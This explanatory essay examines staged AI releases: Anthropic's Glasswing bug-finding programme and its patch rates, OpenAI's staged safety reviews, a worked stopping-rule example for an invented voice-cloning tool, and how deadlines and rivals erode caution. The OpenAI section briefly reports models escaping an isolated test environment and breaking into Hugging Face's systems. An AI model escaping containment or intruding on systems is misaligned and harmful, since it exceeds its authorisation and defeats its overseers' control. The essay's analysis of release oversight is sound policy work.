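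Access widened in several steps. About 50 partners had the model at first, according to Davison (2026) in *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*, and in June Anthropic extended the programme, reportedly to 150 more organisations. In October, it merged Glasswing with another programme for security professionals to create three tiers of access, Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. The same month, Anthropic introduced free scans for open-source projects that ask for them (*Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*, 2026). This is a clever way to widen the benefit, because the software's maintainers receive the findings without anyone new getting the model.

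### How much has the head start achieved?

Anthropic publishes figures for the flaws its models find in open-source software. The table gives the totals that Anthropic (2026) reported for 2 November:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
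| Patched by the maintainers | 629 |

Anthropic also keeps a public ledger of individual findings. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked fixed in the ledger and 4,866 more reported to maintainers, which gives a fix rate of about 4%. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the 217 are part of the 629, which include every reported flaw that a maintainer has since patched, even if the maintainer never replied. Using the 629 gives a rate of about 12%.

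Anthropic believes that patches lag behind its progress because they take a long time, and that the shortage of people to check findings is what slows reporting. This is partly convincing. In late May, Anthropic had counted 97 patches for 1,596 reported flaws, a rate of 6%, so the rate doubled in just over five months even as the number of reports tripled.

Garrity argues in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that the programme is burdening maintainers for little result. The ledger gained only 15 fixes between early September and early November, while the number of possible flaws rose by nearly 12,000. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports they received as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine.

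The curl results look very different from the 94% of reviewed findings that outside firms confirmed. One reason is that most reports no longer go through those firms. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports directly to maintainers, some of whom had asked for unchecked findings. Another is that the 94% includes duplicates and real bugs that a maintainer is unlikely to fix. Sending unchecked reports works around Anthropic's shortage of reviewers, but it leaves the checking to maintainers, many of whom are volunteers.

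Garrity also notes that attackers are known to have exploited only 2 of the 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the company exaggerated the danger. However, the restricted release was meant to prevent exploitation, so a low number would also be expected if it worked. KIberblick points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data. It adds that Anthropic's figures omit fixes that partners such as Microsoft make privately to their own software. The public count therefore understates the total benefit by an unknown amount.

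Maintainers patched 532 flaws between late May and early November, or about 100 a month. At that rate, they would need nearly four years to patch the other 4,458 reported flaws, even if nobody reported any more. Some of these flaws are minor and may never need a patch, but a head start over attackers is likely to last only months.

The slow pace of fixing is a good reason to judge each expansion of access by how many flaws people fix, and to spend more on fixing them. Giving the model to another 100 organisations that only report flaws would mostly add to the backlog of unfixed flaws. But the slow pace is a weak argument against the original restriction, because if Anthropic had released the model to everyone in April, attackers could have looked for the same flaws while nearly all of them were still open.

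The head start is also shrinking. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that other people's models increasingly find the same flaws, so a flaw may not stay secret for 90 days. From January 2027, Anthropic will therefore normally publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them and other flaws after 45 days. Shorter deadlines make sense if attackers would find the flaws anyway, but otherwise publishing an unpatched flaw could help them, so Anthropic should check how often flaws are rediscovered in different kinds of software.

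### OpenAI's reviews before staff use and release

A model can cause harm before any customer uses it. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out how the company now handles its most advanced models from training to release.

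The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes three stages at OpenAI: research, use by staff, and release to customers. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may pause training or hold back the release.

OpenAI treats staff use as a large increase in risk, even though it involves far fewer people than a public release, because the model can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. Before staff use begins, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get round restrictions, and replays records of past coding work to see how it behaves. Before public release, the company runs more safety tests, reviews warnings from staff use and publishes its results. Outside organisations also test the most capable models.

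An internal safety advisory group may check the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. This gives some protection against a product team that wants to launch, though OpenAI is still largely reviewing its own decisions.

These reviews are much better at finding models that break rules than at judging borderline uses. OpenAI's staff are adults who know a lot about AI, so months of staff use would reveal little about how a lonely teenager responds to a companion chatbot. A provider needs a separate staged plan for a use like that, even if the model has passed every review.

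### How to write a stage

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the independent evaluator METR, lists features that developers' policies on severe risks share, including conditions for halting development, a timetable for evaluations and arrangements for accountability. A plan for releasing an ordinary product needs similar elements. The table uses invented details to show what one stage of such a plan might look like for a voice-cloning tool.

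| Part of the plan | Example |
|---|---|
| Entry evidence | In 1,000 varied attempts to clone a voice without the speaker's consent, the tool blocks at least 990 |
| Scope | 2,000 approved customers, who may clone only adults' voices |
| Length | Three months, after which access ends unless someone renews it |
| Stopping rule | Pause once staff confirm that five customers have cloned a voice without consent |
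| Who may widen it | A named safety manager whose pay does not depend on sales |
| If it stops | Delete the cloned voices and tell the speakers |

**Entry evidence** should measure the harm people are worried about against a pass mark fixed in advance. It should not come from the signal used to train the model, as it partly did with GPT-4o. A higher level of risk can require stronger safeguards as well as better results. In *Path to Astra*, for example, OpenAI decided that its Astra model had reached the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity and therefore needed stronger safeguards before release.

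How long a stage should last depends on how long the harm takes to appear. Somebody may not discover for weeks that a stranger has cloned their voice, so a two-day stage could end before the first complaint. If access ends automatically, the company has to justify continuing it, and the trial cannot become permanent by default.

**A stopping rule** has to fit the number of users. Suppose the company would tolerate misuse by 1 customer in 1,000 but not by 5 in 1,000. Among 2,000 customers, it should expect about 2 cases at the lower rate and 10 at the higher one. If cases are independent, the Poisson distribution, which describes how counts of rare events vary, gives the chance of reaching five cases:

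- at the tolerable rate, about 5%, so the company would seldom pause unnecessarily
- at the intolerable rate, about 97%, so it would nearly always pause when it should

With only 200 customers, the company would have a 37% chance of seeing no misuse even at the intolerable rate, so no rule based on counting cases could work well.

These figures assume that staff learn about every case. If they learn of only half, the chance of pausing when misuse occurs at the intolerable rate falls from 97% to 56%. The company should either look for misuse, for instance by checking a random sample of consent recordings, or pause after fewer confirmed cases. A single case should be enough if the harm is very serious, such as when a scammer uses a cloned voice to persuade someone to hand over their savings.

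It should be harder to get permission to widen a release than to pause it. Any member of the safety staff could pause the voice-cloning tool, but only the named manager could restart it or admit more customers. If the manager overrules the staff or changes the pass mark, the company should publish the reason.

### How deadlines and rivals weaken a stage

Setting a launch date in advance can turn a stage of the release into a formality. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed safety testing of the original GPT-4o into about a week and invited staff to a launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI also announced ChatGPT's adult mode for December 2025 before it had an age check that worked well enough. Once customers and investors expect a product on a certain day, a company has more to lose from a failed test, and people look for reasons to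 accept a borderline result. A company can avoid some of this pressure by announcing the conditions for a launch instead of the date.

Deadlines that protect the public can slip too. When Anthropic shortened its disclosure deadlines, it also acknowledged that some serious flaws had remained unpublished past the existing 90-day limit, and it gave the software's maintainers another 30 days. The extra time may well have been right, but exceptions are easier to trust if the developer specifies beforehand who can grant them and how often.

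Rivals' releases can also make a company's caution less useful, as happened to some extent with GPT-2 and Voice Engine. In cybersecurity, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as "a defender's window", a brief period in which AI may give defenders an advantage before dangerous abilities become widely available.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. OpenAI must first judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI itself judges how much risk the change would add. If several companies adopt similar clauses, each can cite the others' releases as a reason to relax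 its own safeguards.

A rival's release changes the baseline against which a company judges the risk of its own release, since users it refuses may go elsewhere, but the change may be small. For example, if a rival's voice-cloning tool has 1 million users and a company adds the same feature to a product with 100 million, most of the people who would use it there may never have tried the rival's. A company's plan can therefore allow a rival's release to bring forward the next review, while still requiring the same evidence before each stage begins.
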